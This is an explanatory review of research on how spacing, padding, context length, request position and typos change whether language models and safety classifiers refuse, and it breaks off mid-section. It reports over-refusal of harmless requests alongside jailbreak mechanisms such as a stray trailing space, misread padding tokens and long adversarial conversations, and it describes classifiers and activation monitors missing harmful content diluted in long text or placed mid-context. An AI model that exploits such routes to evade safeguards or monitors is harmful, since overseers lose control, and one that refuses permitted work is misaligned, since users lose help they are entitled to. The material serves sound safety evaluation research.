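# How formatting, padding, length and position change whether language models refuse

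## Refusals, and changes that leave the request as it was

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as help with fraud or malware, and to answer nearly everything else. Ideally, the decision would depend only on what the user wants and why. In practice, it also depends on the spacing between characters, the filler text around the request, the length of the conversation and where the request appears in it. Some changes to these features make a model refuse harmless requests, and others make it carry out harmful ones. The same change can have opposite effects on different models, and researchers do not agree on why.

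A model can err by refusing a harmless request, called over-refusal, or by carrying out a harmful one, called harmful compliance. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse in plain form. Many papers report harmful compliance as an "attack success rate". A refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that a model declines. A high refusal rate is desirable only when the requests are harmful, so interpreting it requires knowing which requests are in the set.

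### How a chat model comes to refuse

Underneath, a chat model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a huge body of writing and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of how an assistant should behave. Refusals come mostly from this second stage. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the basic recipe as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

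L = α · Σ l(x_h, y_r; θ) + (1 − α) · Σ l(x_b, y_a; θ)

Here x_h is a harmful query and y_r its refusal, while x_b is a benign query and y_a a helpful answer. θ is the model's parameters, and l is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between harmful and benign examples. A larger α makes a model harder to jailbreak but may make it less reliable on ordinary tasks. The formula pairs whole queries with whole responses and doesn't specify which words in a harmful query justify the refusal. A model can therefore also learn refusal triggers, which are harmless wording it associates with refusal because they appeared in harmful examples.

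Developers often add preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes 58,272 such pairs for the language model Apertus. Of these, 53,184 have benign prompts and favour a helpful answer over an over-refusal. Only 5,088 have harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of them and so produced no bad answer to use as the rejected response. This imbalance is consistent with the paper's finding that the instruction tuning lowered attack success but raised over-refusal.

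*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes safety training as often producing a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. But a model can do one without the other, complying with a request it has identified as harmful or refusing one it has not.

In deployed products, a refusal may not come from the model. Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate system that screens inputs or outputs and can block a request before or after the model answers. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 7,664 test prompts, the input classifier blocked 794 requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the classifier. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks on the same prompts, so comparing the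 two models by total refusals would partly measure the effect of Opus 5's classifier.

The request also reaches the model with other text around it. Models read tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation and spaces represented as numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a library for running language models, explains that a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens. A chat template adds control tokens to mark whose turn it is: the system (standing directions on how to act, usually at the start), the user or the assistant. These markers differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model, and either model would do drastically worse with the wrong set. When a model learns to refuse requests in one layout, that behavior is tied to the layout, at least at first.

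All of this has to fit in the context window, the text a model can draw on while it writes a reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, every message, documents, images, tool definitions and the reply itself all count towards it. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens and others have 200,000, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows. A harmful request of thirty words can therefore be a tiny fraction of what the model reads.

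### What the benchmarks count

Four benchmarks recur in experiments on refusal, and they measure rather different things.

HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. It measures the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produces the behaviour. It includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% doesn't exactly give the refusal rate, because a model that replies with an irrelevant paragraph has neither complied nor refused.

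*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types, such as homonyms, figures of speech and violence in video games. Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts made with minimal edits, such as changing "killing a Python process" to killing a person. The team read the replies by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model mixes refusing with answering. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. The current models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's prompts, though they still refused 15.2 to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer and harder benign set.

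Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write such prompts in bulk for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions produced harmful requests and rewrote each as five borderline but harmless ones, and three other models voted to remove any that still looked harmful. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts that a model ought to answer, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). Many later papers use only the hard subset of about 1,000 prompts. These were chosen because at least three leading models had refused them, so refusal rates on the subset are a poor guide to how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests.

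*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks instead of questions to test agents, which are models that use tools such as search or email over many steps. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, or 440 with variants that add hints or leave out details. A harm score from 0 to 1 records how much of the task the agent completed. A separate judge looks for a refusal anywhere in the run, because an agent may call several tools before it refuses. Every task also has a benign version. For example, ordering a forged passport becomes reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The team wrote the benign versions to measure competence and worded them to avoid refusals, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

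Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers detect a refusal. A common shortcut is to search the reply for stock apologies. In the Door-in-the-Face experiments, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which declines in a more conversational tone, the phrase search found 7.0% and the judge found 11.5%.

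### Strict and loose changes

A content-independent change alters the input without changing what the user asks or why. Strictly, the term covers changes to whitespace, markup, the length of the input, the position of the request within it, and padding, which is irrelevant text or tokens around the request.

Desyatirikov (2026) found an example while studying something else in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. The prompts asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a forty-digit number into a sentence and finish it with the name of a fruit. The service refused none of the requests when the digits were written together, but refused 44% when the digits were separated by spaces and the prompt said to remove them. The extra instruction means the two prompts differ by slightly more than spacing, but neither change made the request more dangerous.

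Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 small edits to text and points out that an edit can preserve meaning for a reader while changing the tokens the model receives. A language model then judged whether each edited text kept its original meaning. Edits to formatting and to surface conventions such as quotation marks kept the meaning every time, as did padding, which in this catalogue means a few spaces, newlines or quotation marks at either end. Adding a persona or an emotional appeal in front of the text scored low because the judge often read the result as a different message. The check used few texts, none of them related to refusal, but it is still sensible to separate formatting and padding from edits that add a persona or an emotional appeal.

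Changes to role, stated purpose or system instructions belong in a looser class, because they can change the request itself. Cui and colleagues quote a borderline prompt from OpenAI in which someone who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Without the mention of the shop, the question could come from a shoplifter. A model that answers the first version but hesitates over the second has responded to a difference in the request, and arguably a relevant one. System instructions raise the same difficulty. When Röttger and colleagues added a "guardrail" system prompt to a Mistral model, its full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. Those are still over-refusals, but the model had new instructions to be careful and may have been following them clumsily. Looser changes can show that a model is easy to sway, but they are poor evidence that it ignores content,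 because they change the content too.

Padding can also change the request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) surrounded AgentHarm tasks with four kinds of filler. Random tokens and unrelated fiction are padding in the strict sense. Encyclopedia articles on the task's topic are a doubtful case, and descriptions of other tasks could make it unclear which task the model should carry out.

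People who want to slip past a filter sometimes break up their words, so a model could reasonably treat strange spacing as a faint sign of bad intent, though that would hardly justify refusing to copy a number.

### Three meanings of "both directions"

Papers and commentators say that such changes push refusals "in both directions", and the phrase covers three different findings.

The same change can raise one model's refusal rate and lower another's. Hadeliya and colleagues found that adding 200,000 tokens of random padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% to about 40%, but lowered that of xAI's Grok 4 Fast from about 80%. How far Grok's rate fell is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10% while its results section gives about half the starting rate. Long inputs therefore do not make all models more cautious, or all models less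 cautious.

In other cases, the effect on a single model reverses as the amount of padding grows. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then markedly more as the input approached the limit of its context window. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen at 200,000 tokens and fallen again at 800,000. An experiment that tested only one length would have missed these reversals.

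The phrase can also mean that one model, under one change, starts refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. This is the most worrying of the three because the model is getting worse at telling the requests apart, and adjusting its overall caution would not fix that. It is also the hardest to establish, because a study must test both harmful and harmless requests under the same change, and many studies of harmful requests include no harmless ones.

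### Separating discriminability from criterion

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to distinguish these cases. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes some threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show why a single score is not enough, using a test of whether models know when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

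For refusals, the signal is harm and the report is a refusal. Imagine that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests tend to give more than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, and the model refuses whatever falls above its threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

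d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests (the hits) and FA is the refusal rate on harmless ones (the false alarms). The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

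Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Then d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and c = 0 because 1.28 and −1.28 add to zero. The table compares three possible changes with this starting point.

| | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Worse separation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |

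In the second row the model catches more harmful requests, but it now refuses a quarter of the requests it should answer, and it is no better at telling the two kinds apart. A safety report that gave only the first figure would make this look like an improvement. The third row is the most worrying case of change in both directions. The threshold has stayed at the midpoint, but the two distributions have moved closer together, so both kinds of error increase.

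The formulas assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread. They also fail when a model refuses all or none of a set, because z is then infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this by adding half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. The value of d′ also depends on the test set, so the same model will score lower on OR-Bench's hard prompts than on easy ones. Because d′ measures only what a model does, a model could represent the harm in a request well and still have a low d′ if something else drives its refusals.

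Even so, the formulas show why testing only harmful requests can't establish whether a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to comply. Suppose padding cuts a model's refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 70%. If its refusals of harmless requests also fell, to 2%, the model still separates the two as well as before and is just more willing to comply. If they rose to 30%, it has lost more than half of its discriminability. HarmBench would give the same result in both cases because it has no harmless requests.

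## Padding, length and position in long contexts

Hadeliya and colleagues found the opposite results for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast in an experiment that varied the amount, kind and position of padding. They used the easiest version of 44 AgentHarm tasks, in which the prompt spells out each step and names the first tool to call. All four models could do these tasks without padding, so if a model failed with padding, the likely cause was the padding rather than the difficulty of the task.

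The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, or as far as a model's context window allowed. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, text on the task's topic or a list of other tasks. Some of the listed tasks were harmful, so a model that refused might have been reacting to the list. Random tokens are the cleanest test, and the main refusal results come from placing them after the task.

### Refusals and task scores

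AgentHarm records refusals and task scores separately. The table shows what happened to each as the random padding grew.

| Model and context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million tokens | About 80% without padding, at most half that at 200,000 | Fell to zero at 200,000 |
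| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5, 400,000 tokens | Very high at every length | Stable up to 10,000, not tested further |

Grok's refusal rate fell sharply by either of the paper's figures, but Grok didn't complete more of the harmful tasks, probably because it could no longer complete many tasks of any kind. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. These scores don't support the conclusion that long inputs made Grok more willing to do harm.

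At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks had fallen to about a third of its starting value. The extra refusals explain only part of this drop, because its score on harmless tasks also halved. Its refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens, but its scores were still getting worse. Only DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmful tasks moved in the opposite direction to its refusals, rising a little when they dipped and falling back when they jumped.

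Most refusals came as soon as the model had read the task, but a small share came after at least one tool call. Longer contexts also increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A refusal rate counts both kinds equally, even though an agent that gathers information for a fraud and then declines to send the email has already done some of the work.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusals also rose earlier for some kinds of task than for others. Refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities were among the first to rise, at around 50,000 tokens. This suggests the content of the task still mattered, since padding that made the model refuse everything more often should have raised refusals in all the categories together. But the 44 tasks were spread over eight categories, and five or six tasks per category is very few for this comparison.

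Hadeliya and colleagues also recorded refusals of harmless tasks and found that Grok 4 Fast sometimes refused them. They did not calculate how well each model separated harmful tasks from harmless ones, so it is unclear whether padding changed discriminability or only the criterion. Some tasks could also have been blocked by filters rather than refused by the models, because the team reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, and those companies may run their own filters.

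### Padding tokens read by mistake

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied padding that a model reads because of a software fault. Programs often run several prompts through a model at once, and they fill out the shorter ones with a special padding token to make them all the same length. A mask normally makes the model ignore these tokens, but if a programmer forgets the mask or sets it wrongly, the model reads them as part of the prompt. The team reproduced this fault with up to 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt.

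They measured internal activations and reply quality on ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but measured social bias and harmful compliance on only one, Llama-3.1-8B. This model refused most of 200 harmful HarmBench prompts with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. The researchers did not measure its refusals of harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether padding made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or less inclined to refuse in general.

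Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and harmful and harmless prompts tend to produce different patterns of them. Padding moved these patterns furthest in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models. It had a very similar effect on the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose removal suppresses refusals. But in most models, a score of how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate into two groups dropped only slightly, and the drop had no clear relation to the amount of padding.

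Reply quality fell most in the older and smaller models. Asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave an empty reply with eight padding tokens and gibberish with 16. Llama-3.1-8B's writing did not become incoherent, which may be part of why padding could make its replies harmful. A model that writes gibberish can't give usable instructions, so a low rate of harmful compliance in Llama 2 under the same fault would not have been evidence of safety.

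Length can't explain this result, because 128 tokens is less than a thousandth of the 200,000 that Hadeliya and colleagues used. A more likely explanation is that the model had not been trained to read padding tokens as text, because developers normally mask them during training. Although both experiments involve "padding", they probably tested different weaknesses.

### Harmful requests inside long documents

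Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used ordinary prose, which is closer to what people usually put into a context window than random tokens or software faults. In one of their control conditions, they placed each of 100 plainly worded harmful requests at a random point in unrelated book text. Without the book text, none of the 15 models fulfilled any of the requests. The models fulfilled 4% on average with 16,000 tokens of book text and 5% with 64,000.

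The average changed little, but Gemini 3 Flash changed a great deal, leaving 72% of requests unfulfilled at 16,000 tokens and only 55% at 64,000. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both ended at 91%, while the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% throughout. Because every model started at 100%, this test could detect a fall in refusals but not a rise like the one GPT-4.1-nano showed in the agent experiment.

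"Unfulfilled" also covers more than refusals. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as fulfilling the request, so a vague reply or one about the wrong passage counted as safe. Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests placed in books in the same way, and its accuracy fell from 95% with no book text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. If the model mishandles a quarter of the harmless requests at that length, it probably also mishandled some of the harmful ones it left unfulfilled, rather than refusing them. Mishandling is less likely to explain Gemini 3 Flash's result, since a model has to find a request before it can fulfil it.

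### Length or dilution

Filler makes the input longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects, but for safety classifiers rather than chat models. They tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and lenient settings of the same system separately. They placed harmful and harmless passages in Wikipedia text, with total lengths from about 250 to about 32,000 words.

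Over that range, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. The team then filled inputs of the same length entirely with copies of the harmful passage, so that nothing diluted it. Detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the drop, although length also had some effect. The comparison may overstate the difference somewhat, because a harmful passage repeated hundreds of times could be easier to catch than a single copy.

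The effect of length varied widely between systems. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful passages at the shortest length and almost none at the longest, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard went from 84% to 69%. Across the 15 systems, the share of harmless passages correctly let through fell by only 1.3 points.

That stability might suggest that the classifiers simply became more lenient. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a good test case because Chen and colleagues report both rates needed to calculate d′ and c. In this calculation, a flagged passage takes the place of a refusal.

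| Length of input | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 words | 66.1% | 7.9% | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| About 32,000 words | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.05 | 1.58 |

Llama Guard 3 became far less likely to flag any text, but it also lost more than 40% of its discriminability. Someone who tested it only on harmless text would have seen fewer false alarms and might have concluded that it had improved.

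The team looked for the cause inside six of the classifiers. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, when it predicts the next one. At the point where the classifiers decided between safe and unsafe, the attention on the harmful passage was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest. Strengthening that attention in the parts of the network most responsive to harmful passages improved detection by up to 6.4 points, only a small part of what the classifiers had lost. Cutting the input down to the harmful passage alone helped much more, raising detection from 48% to 70%.

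These classifier failures matter in themselves, but they are weaker evidence about chat models. A classifier has to detect harmful content anywhere in the input, while a chat model usually responds to a particular request and may give it more weight than the surrounding text.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, propose dilution as an explanation for chat models as well. They gave harmful requests to 11 models that read both images and text. Every model failed to refuse more often when it could use tools to zoom in on the image, label its contents, read any writing in it or run code. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

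The more tool calls a model made before answering, the more often it failed to refuse. Takehi and colleagues take this as support for dilution, since each call adds text between the request and the answer. But the models determined how many calls they made, and a model that is about to refuse has little need to zoom in on anything. The pattern could therefore appear even if the extra text had no effect.

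In a second, more informative test, the team replaced the zoom tool with a dummy that returned the original image, and the failure rate barely moved, from 34.0% to 34.2%. The new information from the tool was evidently not what weakened refusals. But both versions lengthened the context and left the model partway through a task when it had to decide whether to refuse, and the test doesn't distinguish between these two possible causes.

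Shortening an input can also weaken refusals, which dilution does not predict. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), an encoder condensed each prompt into a more compact form before the model processed it. With one compression method, a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 62.8% to 10.9%. With another method and a newer Mistral version, the rate fell from 20.5% to 9.0%. The models almost never refused safe prompts, with or without compression, so refusals of safe prompts could not fall enough to show whether the models' threshold for refusing had changed. Compressed prompts and misread padding tokens both reach the model in an unfamiliar form, which may matter as much as length.

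### Where the request stands

There is less evidence on position, and the result that looks most relevant measures task scores rather than refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful tasks fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. A lower score can mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed. They attribute the difference to competence, because padding after the task makes the model connect its instructions with its actions across a long gap, which its training rarely required. If they are right, we can learn little about safety from this result.

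More direct evidence comes from research on attacks. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that the length of the harmless context and the position of the request within it both affect whether models comply with harmful requests.

For safety classifiers, the pattern is clearer. Chen and colleagues placed harmful passages at the start, at the end and at three points between. In prompts of about 250 words, the classifiers caught passages at the two ends 7 percentage points more often than those in the middle. At 16,000 words, the gap was 31 points. Models often have trouble recalling facts from the middle of a long text, and classifiers seem to have similar trouble detecting harmful passages there. Detection at the very end of the prompt also became less reliable as length increased, dropping from 55% at 16,000 words to 31% at 32,000.

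Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image after the last tool call, just before the model wrote its final reply. Failures to refuse fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. This fits the idea that a request has less influence on the decision to refuse when it is further from the answer. But they tested no harmless requests, and repeating any request might make a model more cautious in general.

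In real use, a request usually ends up far back in the context because the conversation has moved on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful help. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh. This effect is much larger than most padding effects, but length was not the only change. The user also kept rewording the request, and the model's earlier concessions stayed in the context, where they could make further concessions more likely.

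### Harmless questions with more text around them

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines whether longer inputs also make models refuse harmless questions, in systems that look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. Each harmless question came with three, five or seven documents. When all the documents were harmless too, they made little difference to how often Llama-3-8B refused. When harmful documents were mixed in, the refusal rate rose steeply and could double. Going from three documents to seven with the same mixture produced roughly 20 to 25% more refusals.

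In this experiment, length mattered mainly when the added text was harmful. The resulting refusals were still over-refusals, because the user asked nothing harmful, but the model was responding to the harmful content rather than to filler. A Qwen model in the same tests over-refused in this way much less often.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that length made little difference. When models were asked to rewrite hateful sentences in inoffensive language, the sentences they wrongly refused were about as long as the rest. But single sentences and handfuls of documents are much shorter than 200,000 tokens. At the longest inputs in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models increasingly declined to answer factual questions that contained a false premise.

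## Spacing, punctuation and layout

Like padding, edits of a few characters can change whether a model refuses a request. Desyatirikov found a recent case by accident while auditing Claude Fable 5.1 for a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a detector recognise a model's text.

### A number with spaces between its digits

The number-copying prompts combined ten sentence openings, such as "I ate", with nine versions of the number, which differed only in the last digit. The model then chose one of four fruits.

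The service refused 3,875 of 8,840 requests (43.8%) when forty digits in the prompt were separated by spaces, and none of 2,304 when the digits were written together. Each refusal had no text and was labelled "cyber", and Desyatirikov attributes the refusals to a safety classifier rather than to the model itself. Both versions of the prompt asked for the same answer, so the classifier was probably reacting to the prompt.

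Desyatirikov also tried shorter numbers, again with spaces between the digits.

| Digits | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4,608 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 28 | 7,104 | 3,400 | 47.9% |
| 31 | 7,776 | 4,092 | 52.6% |
| 34 | 3,104 | 1,064 | 34.3% |
| 40 | 8,840 | 3,875 | 43.8% |

The refusal rate rose from almost zero at 25 digits to nearly half at 28. Beyond that, it did not rise steadily with length, and it depended heavily on the particular digits. At 28 digits, the service refused one combination of opening and number every time. At 31, it refused three of the nine numbers with most of the openings. With a different starting number, the rates were 96% at 28 digits and 84% at 31.

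The 43.8% figure probably overstates how often the service refused a typical spaced prompt. Refusals clustered on two openings, "I gathered" and "I harvested", which the test with the digits written together left out. The total also includes retries, which seem to have gone to prompts that had produced too few answers, so the most-refused prompts count more heavily. In follow-up tests with only the other eight openings, which give a fairer comparison, the service still refused 8.7%, 20% and 36.8% of prompts in three further sets of spaced forty-digit numbers.

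The extra instruction to remove the spaces may also have contributed, since small differences in wording affected refusals elsewhere in the audit. The service refused all eight trial requests that described a number as "the digit 7 written twelve times in a row", but none of the 936 that called it "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7". Sending the extra instruction with an unspaced number would have separated the two causes, but Desyatirikov did not run that test.

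Two sibling models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused none of more than 8,000 spaced prompts in September 2026. In November, Desyatirikov retested both, along with the newer Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and again saw no refusals. The problem was therefore specific to Fable 5.1, or to the classifier in front of it, during one week in September. The audit included no harmful requests, so it can't show whether the problem was a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability) or a lower threshold for refusing (criterion).

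### One stray space

An older result, also found by accident, went in the opposite direction. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reported that one stray space in the input made six of eight open models comply with more of a set of 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 3% to 100% in Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% in Mistral-7B, but only from 15% to 21% in MPT-7B. Llama 2 stayed at zero and Llama 3 rose only to 3%.

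The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. This measure is crude, but it agreed with their own reading in 74 of the 80 replies they checked. Some of the models were also weak at refusing even without an added space. Falcon-7B complied with 73% of those unmodified requests.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to how models read spaces. The software that splits text into tokens usually joins a space to the word after it, so a space is rarely a token of its own. In 10,000 samples of web text, the team found that a lone space most often came before a number. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the last token of the input strongly affects how the reply begins. A lone space at the end of the input makes a number more likely, so the reply can begin with a numbered list instead of an apology. Once the list has begun, the model tends to continue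 it.

The models' replies mostly fit this account. Without the stray space, none of the models began a reply with a number, but with it, many did. The set of likely first tokens also changed a great deal in the affected models and very little in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Llama 2 normally begins every reply with a space, so an extra one is not unusual for it. This suggested a further test, in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples but put a space before each reply for one of them. With the stray space in the input, that copy complied with 23% of the harmful requests and the other with 99%. This is good evidence that refusals weakened mostly because the layout was unfamiliar. The training was only a partial fix, because other punctuation marks still weakened refusals in the copy trained with spaces.

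The stray space did much less harm to other abilities, and Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics problems fell only slightly. Refusal seems to have depended more on the exact layout than arithmetic did. But the team tested no harmless requests, so the stray space may have changed only the threshold for refusing, and not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the stock refusal sentence in its training examples with 15 differently worded ones and kept the explanations that followed. Models trained on these examples answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Models trained on the explanations alone answered even more. A fixed opening phrase therefore seems to make over-refusal more likely, perhaps because it gives the model one easy way to begin almost any refusal.

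### Typing mistakes

Ordinary typing mistakes have smaller effects. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each request had a light version with about three small errors, such as a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop, and a heavy version with a typo in every second word. A judge model compared the replies to the mistyped requests with the replies to the clean ones.

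For the harmful requests, the judge found that 27 of the 294 pairs of replies (9.2%) differed in whether the model refused. The typos led to a refusal in 12 pairs and to compliance in 15. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

Most of the changes came with heavy typos, for which David and colleagues give rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3. These rates probably cover changes in both directions. The paper seems to present them as changes towards compliance, but it counted only 15 of those, and the rates add up to about 22 pairs. If so, light typos changed only about five of 147 decisions. All three models were fairly stable against light typos, the kind a hurried person might make, and Qwen3 was fairly stable even against heavy ones.

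The overall refusal rate fell by only three replies in 294, about one percentage point, because most of the changes cancelled out, so the rate alone would have hidden nearly all of them. Tran describes the same pattern in models answering multiple-choice science questions. Swapping in easily confused words left each model's average score almost unchanged, although around fifty individual answers changed. A study of refusals should therefore compare the replies to each request and its edited version, as well as the two totals.

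David and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests separately. Their judge recorded whether replies to these requests stayed much the same, and with heavy typos only half of Llama's did. The other half includes replies that differed in content or detail, and some where the model had misread the question, so it does not measure over-refusal.

The position of a typo also affected the models' activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team measured how far an edit rotated the activations at the end of the user's message. A mistyped letter ten tokens before the end rotated them by about 5 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated them by 26 degrees, compared with the 35 degrees that typically separate two different prompts. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a single character can matter a great deal when the reply comes straight after it, but the support is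 indirect because the team measured these angles on harmless prompts and did not look at refusals.

Light typos did more damage to a monitor that used Llama's activations at the end of each message to detect malicious requests. With the monitor set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones without typos and 85.4% with them. When the monitor used the average of the activations over the last 16 tokens instead, typos lowered the detection rate by less than one percentage point. The information about harm was still in the model, so the typos had mainly disturbed the activations at the very end of the message.

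Larger benchmarks often combine misspelling with much bigger changes. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how models respond to unsafe instructions, rewrites each instruction in 20 styles, including misspelling, slang, role play, other languages and ciphers, so an average over all 20 reveals little about spelling. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the 20 styles to 17 systems and reports each system's worst style as well as its average, because an average can hide a serious failure. In the cipher styles, a model can also look safer because it is bad at ciphers. If it doesn't reply in the expected cipher, decoding turns its answer into noise, which the judge counts as not complying with the unsafe instruction.

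Rewriting whole sentences can have much larger effects than typos. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the worst sentence form raised harmful compliance by 15% to 71% across 16 models. These figures are worst cases, chosen after trying several forms. Rewriting can also change decisions other than refusals. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found that full paraphrases moved nine leading models' decisions in moral dilemmas by up to 99 percentage points.

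### The same text in different tokens

Changing a prompt's spacing or spelling changes both its text and its tokens. The tokens can also be changed alone, because most words can be split in several ways. For example, a model may have one token for "probable" and others for "prob" and "able". The tokenizer normally splits a word the same way each time, so the model is trained on only one version.

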